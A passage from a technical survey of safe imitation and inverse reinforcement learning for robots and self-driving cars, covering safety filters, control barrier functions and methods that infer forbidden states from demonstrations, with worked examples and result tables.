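1. Start with a policy that meets the requirement, such as standing still, and learn another from the demonstrations.
2. Calculate the new policy's probability of entering an unsafe state.
3. If this is within the limit, add the policy to a collection of safe ones. Otherwise, generate a counterexample, which is a set of the policy's trajectories that enter unsafe states and whose combined probability is above the limit.
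4. Find new reward weights, calculate the best policy for them, and go back to step 2.

The new weights have to favour the demonstrator over the safe policies found so far, and those policies over the counterexamples:

$$\max_{\|\theta\| \le 1}\; \min_{\pi,\, \tilde\pi,\, c}\; \theta \cdot \big[\,k\,(\mu_E - \mu_\pi) + (1-k)\,(\mu_{\tilde\pi} - \mu_c)\,\big]$$

Here μ<sub>E</sub> is the demonstrator's feature expectations, π and π̃ are any two policies from the safe collection, and *c* is a counterexample. With *k* = 1 this is ordinary apprenticeship learning. The algorithm lowers *k* after each unsafe policy and resets it to 1 after each safe one. It stops when a safe policy comes close enough to the demonstrator, or when lowering *k* no longer helps. In the latter case, it returns the safe policy whose features are closest to the demonstrator's.

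In the two-route example, a policy that takes the short route breaks any limit on entering the wet cell, and the counterexample is the short trip, with features (4, 1). Subtracting these from the detour's (6, 0) gives (2, −1), so the update lowers the weight on water but also raises the weight on steps. The model checker will reject any later policy that enters the wet cell too often, but it will not reject one for taking unnecessary steps.

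On the 8-by-8 grid, a limit of 20 per cent led to a policy with a 19.0 per cent chance of entering an unsafe cell, and a limit of 5 per cent led to one with a 4.2 per cent chance. Another test was to balance a pole on a moving cart for up to 200 steps. A state counted as unsafe if the pole leaned more than 20 degrees while the cart was too far out on the same side. All 2,000 demonstrations were safe and lasted the full 200 steps.

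| Policy | Chance of an unsafe state (%) | Average steps before failing |
|---|---|---|
| Apprenticeship learning alone | 49.1 | 165 |
| Limit of 30% | 17.2 | 121 |
| Limit of 10% | 7.2 | 136 |
| Limit of 5% | 0.04 | 83 |
| Safest possible | 0.0 | 8 |

The safest policy lets the pole fall, so the cart never gets far enough from the centre to break the rule. In a third test, the mountain car had to get out of its valley without speeding near the top. With a limit of 20 per cent, the car obeyed the rule but never reached the top in the time allowed.

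Zhou and Li proved that the algorithm always returns a policy that meets the requirement and imitates the demonstrator at least as well as the starting policy does. This guarantees little about performance if the starting policy is to stand still. The proof also applies to the MDP used by the checker, which they had to build from sampled data for the pole and the car. If that model is wrong about the real system, the calculated probability will be wrong too.

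### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function lets a robot check its actions one at a time while it works. The function *h* gives every state a number that is zero or more if the state is safe and negative if it is not. In addition, every safe state must offer at least one action that leads to a next state *s*′ with

$$h(s') \ge \rho\, h(s), \qquad 0 \le \rho \le 1$$

Suppose a robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from a person, and *h* is its distance from the person minus 0.5. At 2.5 metres, *h* is 2. With ρ = 0.8, *h* must be at least 1.6 after the next step and at least 1.28 after the second. The robot may keep approaching, but more and more slowly, and *h* never becomes negative. With ρ = 1, it could not approach at all.

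For a heavy robot that needs time to brake, a suitable *h* has to depend on speed as well as distance. At 2 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 1 metre per second every second, the robot needs 2 metres to stop. If it is closer than that to the limit, no action can keep it from crossing, even though its current state looks safe.

A safety filter applies the condition to whatever action the policy proposes. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, the filter makes the smallest change to the action that satisfies the barrier condition. For a robot that controls its velocity *v* directly, the calculation is

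$$v_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_{v}\; \|v - v_{\text{policy}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla h \cdot v \ge -\alpha h$$

The gradient ∇*h* points in the direction that increases safety fastest, and α sets how quickly the robot may approach the limit. With *h* = 0.5 metres and α = 1 per second, the robot may approach at no more than 0.5 metres per second. If the policy proposes moving at 1 metre per second towards the person and 0.3 sideways, the filter halves the forward speed and leaves the sideways speed unchanged.

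This is a much stronger guarantee than a weighting provides. If the robot starts in a safe state, its model of the dynamics is accurate, and the filter can always find an allowed action, then *h* stays at or above zero whatever reward the policy maximises. A badly inferred reward may still make the robot useless, but it cannot make the robot cross the barrier. Safety then depends on having the right *h*, and designing one by hand for a complicated robot takes expertise and time.

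### Learning the barrier from people

The people who demonstrate a task can also show the robot what they consider dangerous. *Enhancing Safety in Learning from Demonstration Algorithms via Control Barrier Function Shielding* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces SECURE, a system built on this idea. Asking people to demonstrate a collision would be irresponsible, so they demonstrate near-dangerous states, which a robot has to pass through before it can do harm. For example, a person can hold an arm as close to a stationary robot as they would ever want the robot to come.

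A neural network then learns an *h* that is positive for the safe states *S* and negative for the near-dangerous states *N*, by minimising

$$\sum_{s \in S} \max(-h(s),\, 0) + \sum_{s \in N} \max(h(s),\, 0)$$

The task policy comes from adversarial IRL. At each step, SECURE samples a batch of actions from this policy, discards those that fail the barrier condition and averages the rest. If the average fails the condition, SECURE uses the nearest safe action instead. If too few of the sampled actions are safe, it samples more widely and tries again.

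Yang, Chen and colleagues first tested the network on a simple simulated system with a known correct barrier function. After training on 1,600 labelled states, it misclassified 1.9 per cent of the safe states and 4.1 per cent of the unsafe ones. Misclassifying an unsafe state is more serious, because the filter may let the robot enter it.

They then compared SECURE with adversarial IRL alone on three tasks. In the first, a simulated car had to cross an area full of randomly moving cars. In the second, a simulated arm had to push a tall block without knocking it over. In the third, a real arm cut food next to a person's arm.

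| Task | Success, IRL alone (%) | Success, SECURE (%) | Dangerous runs, IRL alone (%) | Dangerous runs, SECURE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving cars | 46.8 | 49.2 | 75.4 | 4.2 |
| Tall block | 52.9 | 96.6 | 31.3 | 0.0 |
| Cutting food | 80 | 90 | 100 | 0 |

The improvement is large, but SECURE also had the near-dangerous states and a model of the dynamics, which the other method lacked. The result for cutting food comes from only ten runs of each method. A robot that touched the person's arm on one run in five, on average, would still have about an 11 per cent chance of completing ten runs without touching it.

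Twelve people also taught a robot to serve coffee while they reached for books nearby. They showed it how close it could come to their arms and how far it could tilt the cup. The policies came from behaviour cloning, so the filter does not need an inferred reward. Ratings were highest when the policy had learned from everyone's demonstrations and the barrier only from the participant's own, but with so few people the differences were not statistically significant. One participant said the robot followed their comfort zone exactly, while another found a barrier learned from the whole group overly safe.

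Yang, Chen and colleagues describe SECURE's assurances as empirical, not absolute. The quality of the labels and the network limits how good the barrier can be, and the method assumes that everything in the task demonstrations is safe.

Vishwakarma, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation*, do without safety labels. They restrict the discriminator in adversarial imitation learning to the form

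$$D(s, s') = h(s') - h(s) + \alpha(h(s))$$

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. This expression is zero or more exactly when a step satisfies the barrier condition, so the learned reward and the barrier come from the same *h*. The method treats the expert's states as safe and the learner's as unsafe. It reduced collisions in simulation, and a real robot avoided obstacles in arrangements it had not met in training.

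However, this labelling is crude because a learner that imitates well visits the same states as the expert, so the same state can be labelled both safe and unsafe. The method may also learn to avoid a harmless state only because the expert never visited it.

### Filtering during training

A filter that runs all the time uses computing power and needs good estimates of the robot's state, and the policy may come to depend on it. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) instead used a filter during training and tried to remove it afterwards. They wrote the barrier functions and the task reward by hand, but a reward inferred from demonstrations could replace the handwritten reward.

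During training, the filter corrects each unsafe action before the simulated robot carries it out. The policy also receives a penalty that grows with the size of the violation and of the correction:

$$r_{\text{safety}} = \min\big(\nabla h \cdot v_{\text{policy}} + \alpha h,\; 0\big) + e^{-\|v_{\text{policy}} - v_{\text{safe}}\|^2/\sigma^2} - 1$$

Both parts are zero when the filter has nothing to correct, so the policy learns to propose actions that are already safe. The researchers tested the method on a simulated agent that had to reach a goal without hitting walls or obstacles. The table gives its success rate in 1,000 random environments.

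| Training | With the filter in use (%) | Without the filter in use (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0 | 92.7 |
| Filter only | 98.8 | 38.7 |
| Penalty only | – | 91.9 |
| Neither | – | 51.4 |

A policy trained with the filter but no penalty did worse when run without the filter than one trained with no protection. Its unsafe actions had no consequences during training, so it did not learn to stop proposing them.

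The penalty accounts for most of the success without a filter. Adding the filter during training made training faster and safer, but it raised the success rate when the policy ran without it by less than one percentage point. That gain grew to about four points when random disturbances affected the agent's movements. Learning to act safely did not fully replace the filter, since even the best policy failed about seven times as often without it.

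The method also worked on a real humanoid robot, the Unitree G1. Without a filter, the robot avoided obstacles even when its operators commanded it to walk into them, and it climbed stairs 30 centimetres high. With a policy trained without the barrier, the robot caught its feet on the stairs and stumbled.

Yang, Werner and colleagues also proved a limit on the error caused by updating a robot's velocity only at intervals. Under the filter, *h* may fall slightly below zero, by an amount that approaches zero as the interval shrinks. The proof covers a robot that moves at exactly the velocity the filter chooses, but not the trained policy acting alone.

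### Filtering driving plans

A self-driving car can rule out dangerous plans before a learned reward ranks the rest. *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues, 2022) presents DriveIRL, which was developed at the self-driving company Motional and was the first planner based on IRL to drive a car in dense city traffic. DriveIRL typically generates 50 to 150 plans, ranging from hard braking to moderate acceleration. A safety filter removes some of them, and a neural network then scores the rest by how closely they resemble expert driving. The network learned to score plans with maximum-entropy IRL from over 500 hours of driving in Las Vegas.

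The filter tests every plan against the same imagined emergency, in which all the other vehicles brake at 3.5 m/s². The car follows its plan for one second, then gradually increases its braking to 2.5 m/s². If the gap to the vehicle ahead would ever fall below 1.5 metres, the filter removes the plan. Any remaining plan leaves the car a way to stop safely after the first second.

Suppose both vehicles are travelling at 10 metres per second, or 36 km/h. The one in front would stop after about 14 metres. The car behind would travel 10 metres in the first second and about 23.5 more while braking. A plan to maintain speed therefore passes only if the current gap is at least about 21 metres.

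The guarantee holds only under these assumptions. If the vehicle ahead hits a wall, it stops much faster than the assumed limit of 3.5 m/s². The car has some margin, because its plans include braking at 5 m/s², twice as hard as the filter assumes.

In 3,000 replayed traffic scenarios, the filter reduced the collision rate from 0.3 to 0.1 per cent and the rate of tailgating from 1.7 to 0.6 per cent. With the filter, the car made slightly less progress and the ride was slightly less comfortable. The learned reward was fairly safe even without the filter, and the difference in collisions may be only a handful of cases. The other vehicles in the replays could not react to the car, which probably made the collision rates too high.

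Removing unsafe plans mattered more during training. DriveIRL learns from a recorded drive by treating the generated plan closest to what the human did as the demonstration. The human drove safely, but the closest plan may run into another vehicle. When Phan-Minh and colleagues left such plans in, the collision rate on a separate set of scenarios rose from 0.1 to 3.6 per cent, because the network had learned to prefer some plans that lead to crashes.

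They also drove the car on the Las Vegas Strip with a safety driver. Without the filter, it drove itself for 8.8 of 11 miles, and the safety driver intervened twice because of its behaviour. With the filter, it drove itself for 6.9 of 8.5 miles, and the driver took over only where the test rules required it. These distances are far too short to measure how often the car would crash.

A later Motional paper, *TreeIRL* (Tomov, Lee and colleagues, 2025), reports that DriveIRL needed multiple takeovers by the safety driver. Most of its plans accelerate or brake too much for the situation, and sometimes the filter removes all of them, leaving none for the learned reward to score.

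TreeIRL therefore generates plans by searching through possible sequences of actions and simulating their consequences. It then uses the learned reward to pick the most human-like plan. In simulation and on more than 500 miles of roads around Las Vegas, TreeIRL had the best overall balance of safety, progress, comfort and resemblance to human driving among the planners tested.

The search uses a hand-written reward with a large penalty for collisions. It finds better plans than DriveIRL's generator, but the penalty is again only weighed against the rest of the reward, so it does not rule out a plan that ends in a collision.

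## Can forbidden states be inferred from safe demonstrations?

To learn what a safety filter should block, SECURE used demonstrations in which people deliberately came close to danger. Constraint inference tries to learn this from demonstrations that stayed within the limits. It looks for places that people avoided even though going there would have earned them more reward.

*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the idea with a cartoon. Two bridges lead to a goal, and the lower one is quicker. In the real world a lion sits on the lower bridge, but the robot's simulator doesn't include it. A robot that watches an expert take the slower bridge can infer that the lower one is off limits without knowing why.

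The inference depends on knowing what the expert wanted. If the robot did not know that the expert was in a hurry, it could not rule out that the expert chose the upper bridge for its view. Most methods therefore assume that the robot already knows the task reward, such as −1 for each step, and has to infer only the constraint.

### The shortcut nobody took

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this reasoning into a rule. They start from the maximum-entropy model. A constraint *C* removes some trajectories altogether, so the probability of *N* demonstrations that all obey it is

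$$P(\text{demonstrations} \mid C) = \frac{1}{Z(C)^N} \prod_{i=1}^{N} e^{R(\tau_i)}$$

*Z*(*C*) is the sum of *e*<sup>*R*(τ)</sup> over the trajectories that *C* allows. If *C* forbids any demonstration, the probability of the whole set of demonstrations is zero.

The rewards of the demonstrations are fixed, so the only way to make them more probable is to make *Z*(*C*) smaller. Forbidding a trajectory reduces *Z*(*C*) in proportion to how probable that trajectory was before. The best constraint is therefore the one that removes the most probability from the expected behaviour without removing a demonstration:

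$$C^* = \arg\max_{C}\; P_0(\text{trajectories that break } C) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{every demonstration obeys } C$$

*P*<sub>0</sub> is the probability before adding the constraint. Avoiding a place is evidence of a constraint only to the extent that people would otherwise have gone there.

In the two-route example, suppose the observer knows that each step has a reward of −1, has no reward term for water, and sees 10 detours in 10 trips. With β = 1 and no constraint, the short route has a probability of 0.88 and the detour 0.12, so ten detours in a row have a probability of about 6 in ten billion. If the wet cell is banned, the detour is the only route left, and each demonstration has a probability of 1. But if the person crosses the wet cell even once, the probability of the demonstrations under the ban drops to zero, and the observer has to reject the ban.

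These numbers make the evidence for a ban look stronger than it is, because they don't account for the possibility that the person merely dislikes water. Someone with no ban and a penalty of *w* = 5 would also take ten detours in a row 62 per cent of the time. Ten detours show that something keeps the person off the short route, but they barely help distinguish a rule from a strong preference.

The demonstrations also do not show which cell is forbidden. The short route passes through three cells between S and G, and a ban on any one of them removes the same 88 per cent.

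### Adding one ban at a time

If the observer may forbid any combination of states and actions, the rule forbids everything the demonstrators did not do, because every trajectory that nobody demonstrated adds to *Z*(*C*). This constraint is much too restrictive, since the robot could then only repeat what was demonstrated.

Scobee and Sastry avoid this by considering small bans, each covering a single state, a single action or a single feature, and adding them one at a time:

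1. Predict how someone with the known reward would behave under the bans found so far.
2. For each remaining ban that every demonstration obeys, calculate the share of predicted trajectories that would break it.
3. Take the ban with the largest share.
4. If it brings the predictions closer to the demonstrations by more than a set threshold, keep it and go back to step 1. Otherwise, stop.

Step 2 needs a small change to the forward pass of Ziebart and colleagues, which counts how often people visit each state. A trajectory that enters a cell three times must count only once, because banning the cell removes that trajectory only once.

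Choosing the best combination of bans is NP-hard, but after *i* rounds the greedy method is guaranteed to remove at least a fraction 1 − ((*i* − 1)/*i*)<sup>*i*</sup> of the probability that the best *i* bans would remove. This fraction is 75 per cent for two bans and never less than about 63 per cent.

The stopping rule measures the mismatch between predictions and demonstrations by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical. On the two-route grid, banning the wet cell reduces the divergence from 2.13 to 0, far more than the threshold of 0.1 that Scobee and Sastry used in their experiments. They chose this measure because it depends on the proportions in the data, not the number of demonstrations. The drawback is that a single detour produces the same reduction as ten, so the algorithm would ban the wet cell after one detour, even though unconstrained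 people take the detour 12 per cent of the time.

They first tested the algorithm on a 9-by-9 grid where the agent could also move diagonally and had to find a short path from the bottom left corner to the bottom right. The hidden constraints included states, actions and a feature of certain cells. From 100 demonstrations, the algorithm recovered constraints of all three kinds. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, a move that people heading for that goal would rarely make even if it were allowed. With fewer than 10 demonstrations and a very low threshold, it matched the data closely but inferred many constraints that did not exist.

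The second test used recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. Scobee and Sastry divided the floor into cells one foot wide. They learned the ordinary walking reward from people crossing the same space without the obstacle, then looked for forbidden cells. The algorithm found the obstacle in the middle, but also inferred three spurious constraints elsewhere. It did not mark every cell of the obstacle, but forbidding the cells it did mark made paths through the others unlikely. A lower threshold would have filled in more of the obstacle, but would probably have added more spurious constraints.

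### Constraints as neural networks

A robot with many joints has too many states to test one by one. Anwar and colleagues replace the list of bans with a neural network ζ, which gives each state and action a number between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (allowed). The score of a trajectory is the product of the scores of its steps. Training follows the gradient of the same likelihood:

$$\nabla L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla \log \zeta(\tau_i) \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\big[\nabla \log \zeta(\tau)\big]$$

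The policy π maximises the known reward while satisfying the constraints set by the current network. The first term raises the scores of what the demonstrator did, and the second lowers the scores of what the policy does. The two terms cancel where the policy and the demonstrator behave alike, which leaves low scores for high-reward behaviour that the demonstrator avoided. The policy then has to find another way to earn reward, and the process repeats. An extra term favours scores near 1, so that the network forbids as little as possible.

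This method needs no model of the dynamics, because the policy can learn by trial and error in a simulator. But the derivation covers only deterministic dynamics and constraints that the demonstrator never breaks.

One test resembles the vacuum robot that dumps its dirt. An agent is supposed to drive clockwise round a track and earns 3 points whenever it enters a golden tile. Without a constraint, it moved on and off the same tile and outscored the expert, who drove round as intended. With the learned constraint, it matched the expert. The method also reached expert level with two simulated robots, one with 18 state variables and one with 113. Both could run backwards more easily than forwards, but the hidden constraint stopped them from going back more than 3 units. An adversarial method did equally well at this stage, while a plain classifier trained to tell the expert's trajectories from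 an unconstrained agent's did much worse.

### How often do the learned constraints fail?

*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) compared several methods on the same tasks. Five of the tasks used simulated robots with a limit on how far they could move in one direction. Two used recorded traffic on German motorways, with either a speed limit of 40 metres per second or a minimum distance of 20 metres from other cars. Nobody knows exactly which limits human drivers respect, so the demonstrations came from agents trained with the true constraint.

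They also introduced VICRL, which learns a probability distribution over how permissible each action is instead of a single score. This makes its policies more cautious where the data leave the constraint uncertain. The table gives the percentage of 100 test runs in which each method's policy broke the true constraint. The maximum-entropy column shows results for Anwar and colleagues' approach.

| Task | Maximum entropy | Classifier | Adversarial | VICRL |
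|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 40 | 47 | 0 | 0 |
| Ant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Pendulum | 73 | 58 | 100 | 39 |
| Walker | 19 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Swimmer | 88 | 84 | 42 | 59 |
| Motorway speed | 31 | 33 | 14 | 24 |
| Motorway distance | 41 | 33 | 19 | 31 |

No method was best throughout. The adversarial method broke the motorway limits least often, but it drove badly and earned far less reward than VICRL. Although every constraint in the table is just a threshold on one quantity, the best policy still broke the speed limit in 14 of 100 runs. A learned constraint of this quality might help a planner, but it could not replace a safety filter.

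Liu and colleagues also made some demonstrations unsafe by mixing random actions into the expert's behaviour. As the share of half-cheetah demonstrations with a violation rose from 20 to 50 to 80 per cent, the learned policies broke the constraint more often and earned less reward. The maximum-entropy method performed best, though it too got much worse at 80 per cent.

### Rules that people sometimes break

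Some rules have exceptions, such as a speed limit in an emergency. *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, 2021) therefore replaces bans with a learned penalty for each state, action and feature. The total reward is the known task reward minus these penalties, which the algorithm fits with a version of maximum causal entropy IRL. In the two-route example, 8 detours in 10 trips again give a penalty of 3.39 for the wet cell. The two crossings help determine the size of the penalty and don't rule it out.

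As with any penalty in a reward, though, the robot can trade these away. To recover something like a ban, Glazier and colleagues turn each penalty *p* into a probability that the state or action is forbidden:

$$P(\text{forbidden}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(p-\sigma)/\sigma}}$$

Here σ measures the typical spread of the rewards with and without the learned penalties. A penalty of σ gives 50 per cent, and a penalty of 3σ gives 88 per cent. Even a penalty of zero gives 27 per cent, so the result is better read as a score than as a probability.

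On the 9-by-9 grid with hard constraints, counting everything above 60 per cent as forbidden produced fewer false bans than Scobee and Sastry's method when there were few demonstrations, and about as many when there were more. Glazier and colleagues then used random grids where actions failed 10 per cent of the time and each violation had a penalty of 50, equivalent to about a dozen extra steps. Both false bans and missed constraints became much rarer as the number of demonstrations grew to 100.

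They also built an agent that makes decisions the way some psychologists think people do, by shifting its attention at random between the goal and the constraints until one action stands out. It took shorter paths and broke fewer constraints than an agent that averaged a goal-seeking policy with a cautious one. The demonstrators in these tests were computed policies, so we don't yet know whether the agent makes trade-offs as people do.

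### One rule, many tasks

A kitchen robot should not break plates, whether it is making toast or clearing the table. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) uses the fact that such rules hold across tasks to distinguish forbidden actions from those the demonstrators merely had no reason to take.

On the two-route grid, ten trips from S to G could not show which of the three cells on the short route was forbidden. Suppose the same person also carries one parcel from S to the cell to its right, and another from G to the cell to its left. These errands show that both dry cells are allowed. If a single forbidden cell explains the detours, it must be the wet one.

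Kim and colleagues set up the inference as a game. In each round, a learner for every task *k* finds the policy π<sub>k</sub> that earns the most reward under the current constraint. An opponent then looks for a cost function *c* that makes the learners look as bad as possible compared with the demonstrators:

$$\max_{c}\; \sum_{k} \Big( \mathbb{E}_{\pi_k}\Big[\sum_t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrator } k}\Big[\sum_t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \Big)$$

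The opponent must choose one cost function for all the tasks, and the demonstrators must count as safe under that function. The opponent therefore gains nothing by forbidding a place that a demonstrator visits in another task.

For a single task, the researchers proved that enough rounds produce a policy that earns at least as much reward as the demonstrator and is almost as safe under the true constraint. The true constraint must be among the functions the opponent can choose, but the demonstrator need not be optimal. When the researchers restricted the opponent to straight-line limits on a simulated ant's speed or position, the game recovered the true limits. When they added noise to the demonstrator's actions, the game no longer recovered those limits, but the resulting policy was just as safe as the demonstrator and earned more reward.

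In the multi-task test, the ant had to cross a maze from the left to one of several cells on the right. The learners trained in a version where they could walk through the walls, and had to infer from the demonstrations where the walls were. With data from one task, the network learned spurious walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning ten separate constraints, one per task, and combining them also failed. Learning a single constraint from all ten tasks together roughly recovered the maze.

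The number of tasks needed depends on the aim. To determine the constraint completely, Kim and colleagues require as many different demonstrators as there are state-action pairs (36 on the two-route grid), and every demonstrator must reach the constraint's limit. Doing well on average at further tasks of the same sort requires far fewer tasks, because the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible constraints.

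### When nobody knows what the demonstrators wanted

Drivers recorded at a junction have different destinations and vary in how much they care about speed or comfort. An observer may know none of this but still be confident that they all drove safely. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows that knowing the demonstrations are safe is enough to find some policies that are certain to be safe.

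Their method, CoCoRL, uses the ceilings on average cost from constrained MDPs and assumes that each cost is a weighted sum of known features. Neither the weights nor the ceilings need to be known. If two policies both stay under a ceiling, so does any mixture of them, because the average cost of the mixture lies between theirs. Every policy whose feature expectations are a mixture of the demonstrators' is therefore safe:

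$$\mu(\pi) = \sum_{i} \lambda_i\, \mu(\pi_i), \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_i \lambda_i = 1$$

The robot looks for the policy in this set that earns the most under its own reward.

Suppose one person in the two-route example always takes the detour, with feature expectations (6, 0), and another crosses the wet cell on 2 trips out of 10, with (5.6, 0.2). A robot restricted to mixtures of these two behaviors may cross on up to 2 trips in 10 to save time. If the true limit is 0.5 wet cells per trip, the robot is more careful than necessary. It also can't take 8 steps along the dry route, because (8, 0) is not a mixture of the two, although moving slowly there is probably harmless.

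Lindner and colleagues proved that no larger set of policies is guaranteed to be safe, because for any policy outside the set, some constraint fits all the demonstrations and forbids that policy. Kim and colleagues object that a robot limited to mixtures of demonstrated behaviour may do very badly at a new task. Both points are right, and they reflect the information available to each method. An observer who doesn't know the demonstrators' rewards cannot tell whether they avoided a shortcut because it was forbidden or because they didn't want to take it.

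Ordinary IRL also works without known rewards, but it cannot give the same guarantee. Suppose the ceiling is 0.2 wet cells per trip, and someone who cares only about saving steps crosses on exactly 2 trips in 10. A reward function can make this mixture optimal only if the two routes have equal total reward, which means *w* = 2. Crossing on every trip is then also optimal, but it results in 1 wet cell per trip, five times the ceiling.

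The problem is worse with two demonstrators. If a second person has the same ceiling but minds each step three times as much, the routes tie for that person at *w* = 6. No single penalty for water explains both people's choices, even though they follow the same rule.

The experimental results matched the theory. On 10-by-10 grids with 20 goals and 10 cells that the agent could visit only a limited number of times, CoCoRL always returned safe policies, and their rewards approached the best safe value as demonstrations were added. Lindner and colleagues compared it with three ways of using IRL, none of which learned safe policies, even though one was given the demonstrators' true rewards.

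In a simulated four-way junction, the IRL policies mostly avoided crashes, since crashes also reduced their reward, but ignored speed limits and safe distances when doing so increased it. CoCoRL stayed safe and earned high rewards after about 200 demonstrations. With fewer, its optimiser sometimes found no policy inside the small safe set, and the car fell back on standing still before the junction. The safety guarantee also requires every demonstrator to have been safe, which is hard to check on a real road.

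### Doing without an explicit constraint

The networks above multiply the scores of a trajectory's steps, so a single unfamiliar-looking step can make them reject the whole trajectory. Even a hundred steps that each score 0.99 have a product of only 0.37. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) argue in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* that this makes robots too cautious and gives them no credit for returning to safety after a doubtful step.

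The SafeQIL algorithm penalizes unfamiliar states without inferring a constraint. It trains a discriminator to estimate the likelihood, *d*, that a state comes from the demonstrations. The robot mostly receives the known task reward in familiar states, where *d* is high, and mostly a penalty of log *d* in unfamiliar ones. In unfamiliar states, the algorithm also discourages the robot from valuing an action more highly than the expert's action in a similar state. An action that leads back to familiar states still gets a good value, because the task reward resumes there.

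For each of four simulated tasks, Papadopoulos and Vouros recorded 40 demonstrations by people using a keyboard. The demonstrators never broke a constraint, so their constraint cost was zero.

| Task | Cost, no constraint | Cost, VICRL | Cost, SafeQIL | Reward, SafeQIL | Reward, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching goals | 49.2 | 63.0 | 34.2 | 5.3 | 11.4 |
| Circling within a boundary | 392.2 | 5.5 | 29.3 | 27.1 | 24.3 |
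| Pressing buttons | 299.3 | 34.7 | 70.1 | −3.8 | 14.1 |
| Pushing an object | 245.4 | 55.8 | 57.2 | −0.6 | 7.5 |

SafeQIL reduced the cost by 30 to 92 per cent compared with an agent that ignored the constraints. VICRL had a lower cost than SafeQIL on three of the four tasks, but earned even less reward on the last two. The human demonstrators had a lower cost than either method on every task and earned more reward than SafeQIL on three. On the button task, SafeQIL's cost varied between training runs by about as much as its average. Forty safe demonstrations were not enough for these methods to infer what the demonstrators were avoiding.

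### Learning without unsafe data

Most of the neural methods learn what is forbidden by letting a policy try it. This is harmless in a simulator, but a real robot would have to break the rule many times to discover it. Methods that learn from a fixed dataset avoid this trial and error, but the main one, ICSDICE, needs recordings from policies that may have been unsafe.

The most recent alternative, *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, October 2026), also infers constraints from shortcuts the expert didn't take, using a dynamics model learned from the safe demonstrations to generate them. Starting from a state the expert visited, the algorithm changes the expert's actions slightly and uses the model to predict the next few steps. It adds the reward of those steps to an estimate of the reward the robot could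 still get afterwards. If the total is higher than the expert's, the predicted path must have broken a constraint at some point, since an optimal expert would otherwise have taken it.

A second source of evidence comes from the demonstrations themselves. Suppose a robot earns more the further left it goes, and the expert moves left until *x* = −3 and stops there. Something must be holding the expert back. The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which describe the best solution to a constrained problem, make this exact. Leaving out the dynamics, and writing the constraint as *c* ≤ 0, they require

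$$\nabla R = \lambda \nabla c, \qquad \lambda \ge 0, \qquad \lambda c = 0$$

If the expert could earn more reward by changing its path slightly, a constraint must be preventing that change, and a constraint can do so only where the expert is exactly at its limit. Zhang and colleagues train a neural network for *c* to satisfy an approximate version of these conditions on the demonstrations and to be positive, on average, along the imagined paths that earn too much reward.

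When the form of the constraint was known and only its threshold had to be inferred, a single demonstration gave an estimate of −2.98 for a half-cheetah whose true limit was −3. For an ant with the same limit, the estimate was −2.05, which is stricter than necessary.

The experiments on constraints of unknown shape used four mazes with hidden obstacles. Each method was scored on the overlap between its predicted forbidden region and the true one, where 1 is a perfect match. The new method averaged 0.707 and ICSDICE averaged 0.425. Each method had to mark the same 15 per cent of the maze as forbidden, so the score mainly tests whether it put the obstacles in the right place. Robots that planned with the new method's maps spent 4 to 9 per cent of their time inside the true obstacles, compared with 14 to 21 per cent for ICSDICE. Robots that planned with the true map still spent up to 6 per cent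 of their time inside obstacles, because they cut across corners.

On five simulated robots, the new method reduced violations by 35 to 97 per cent compared with ICSDICE. Violations fell most for the simulated ant, which broke its constraint in about 3 of 1,000 time steps instead of 88. The new method learned the constraint from 50,000 recorded steps of safe behaviour, while ICSDICE had those and another 200,000 from other policies.

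The method depends heavily on the expert being optimal and the reward being known. If a person took the longer of two dry corridors by mistake, the method would treat the shorter one as forbidden. It can also attribute a violation to the wrong part of a path. On the two-route grid, the imagined short trip earns 2 more than the detour, so the algorithm correctly infers that the trip breaks a rule somewhere. But it then trains the network to raise the average score of the whole trip, including the two dry cells that the person was allowed to enter.

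## Does what was learned stay safe in a new task or on a new robot?

Suppose two robots move from the two-route grid to the building where the dry route takes 14 steps, ten more than the wet one. One robot learned a penalty of *w* = 3.39 for the wet cell by watching a person take the detour on 8 trips out of 10. Its total reward is −7.39 for crossing the wet cell and −14 for staying dry, so it crosses. The other robot inferred a ban from watching someone who never crossed, so it takes the 14-step dry route.

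Which robot is right depends on why the demonstrator avoided the water. If they only dislike wet shoes, they would probably cross too when the dry way is that long, and the robot with the ban wastes ten steps on every trip. If the water is lying on a live cable, crossing is unacceptable however many steps it saves. Ten detours on the old grid give little evidence about which reason the demonstrator had.

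Researchers disagree about whether a robot has to learn a constraint separately from the reward at all.

### Folding the constraint into the reward

Constraint inference with neural networks usually involves three nested problems. Let *J*(π, *f*) be the average total of *f* under the policy π. The task reward *r* is known, π<sub>E</sub> is the demonstrator's policy, and the algorithm has to find the cost function *c*:

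$$\max_{c}\; \max_{\lambda > 0}\; \min_{\pi}\; \big[\, J(\pi_E,\, r - \lambda c) - J(\pi,\, r - \lambda c) \,\big]$$

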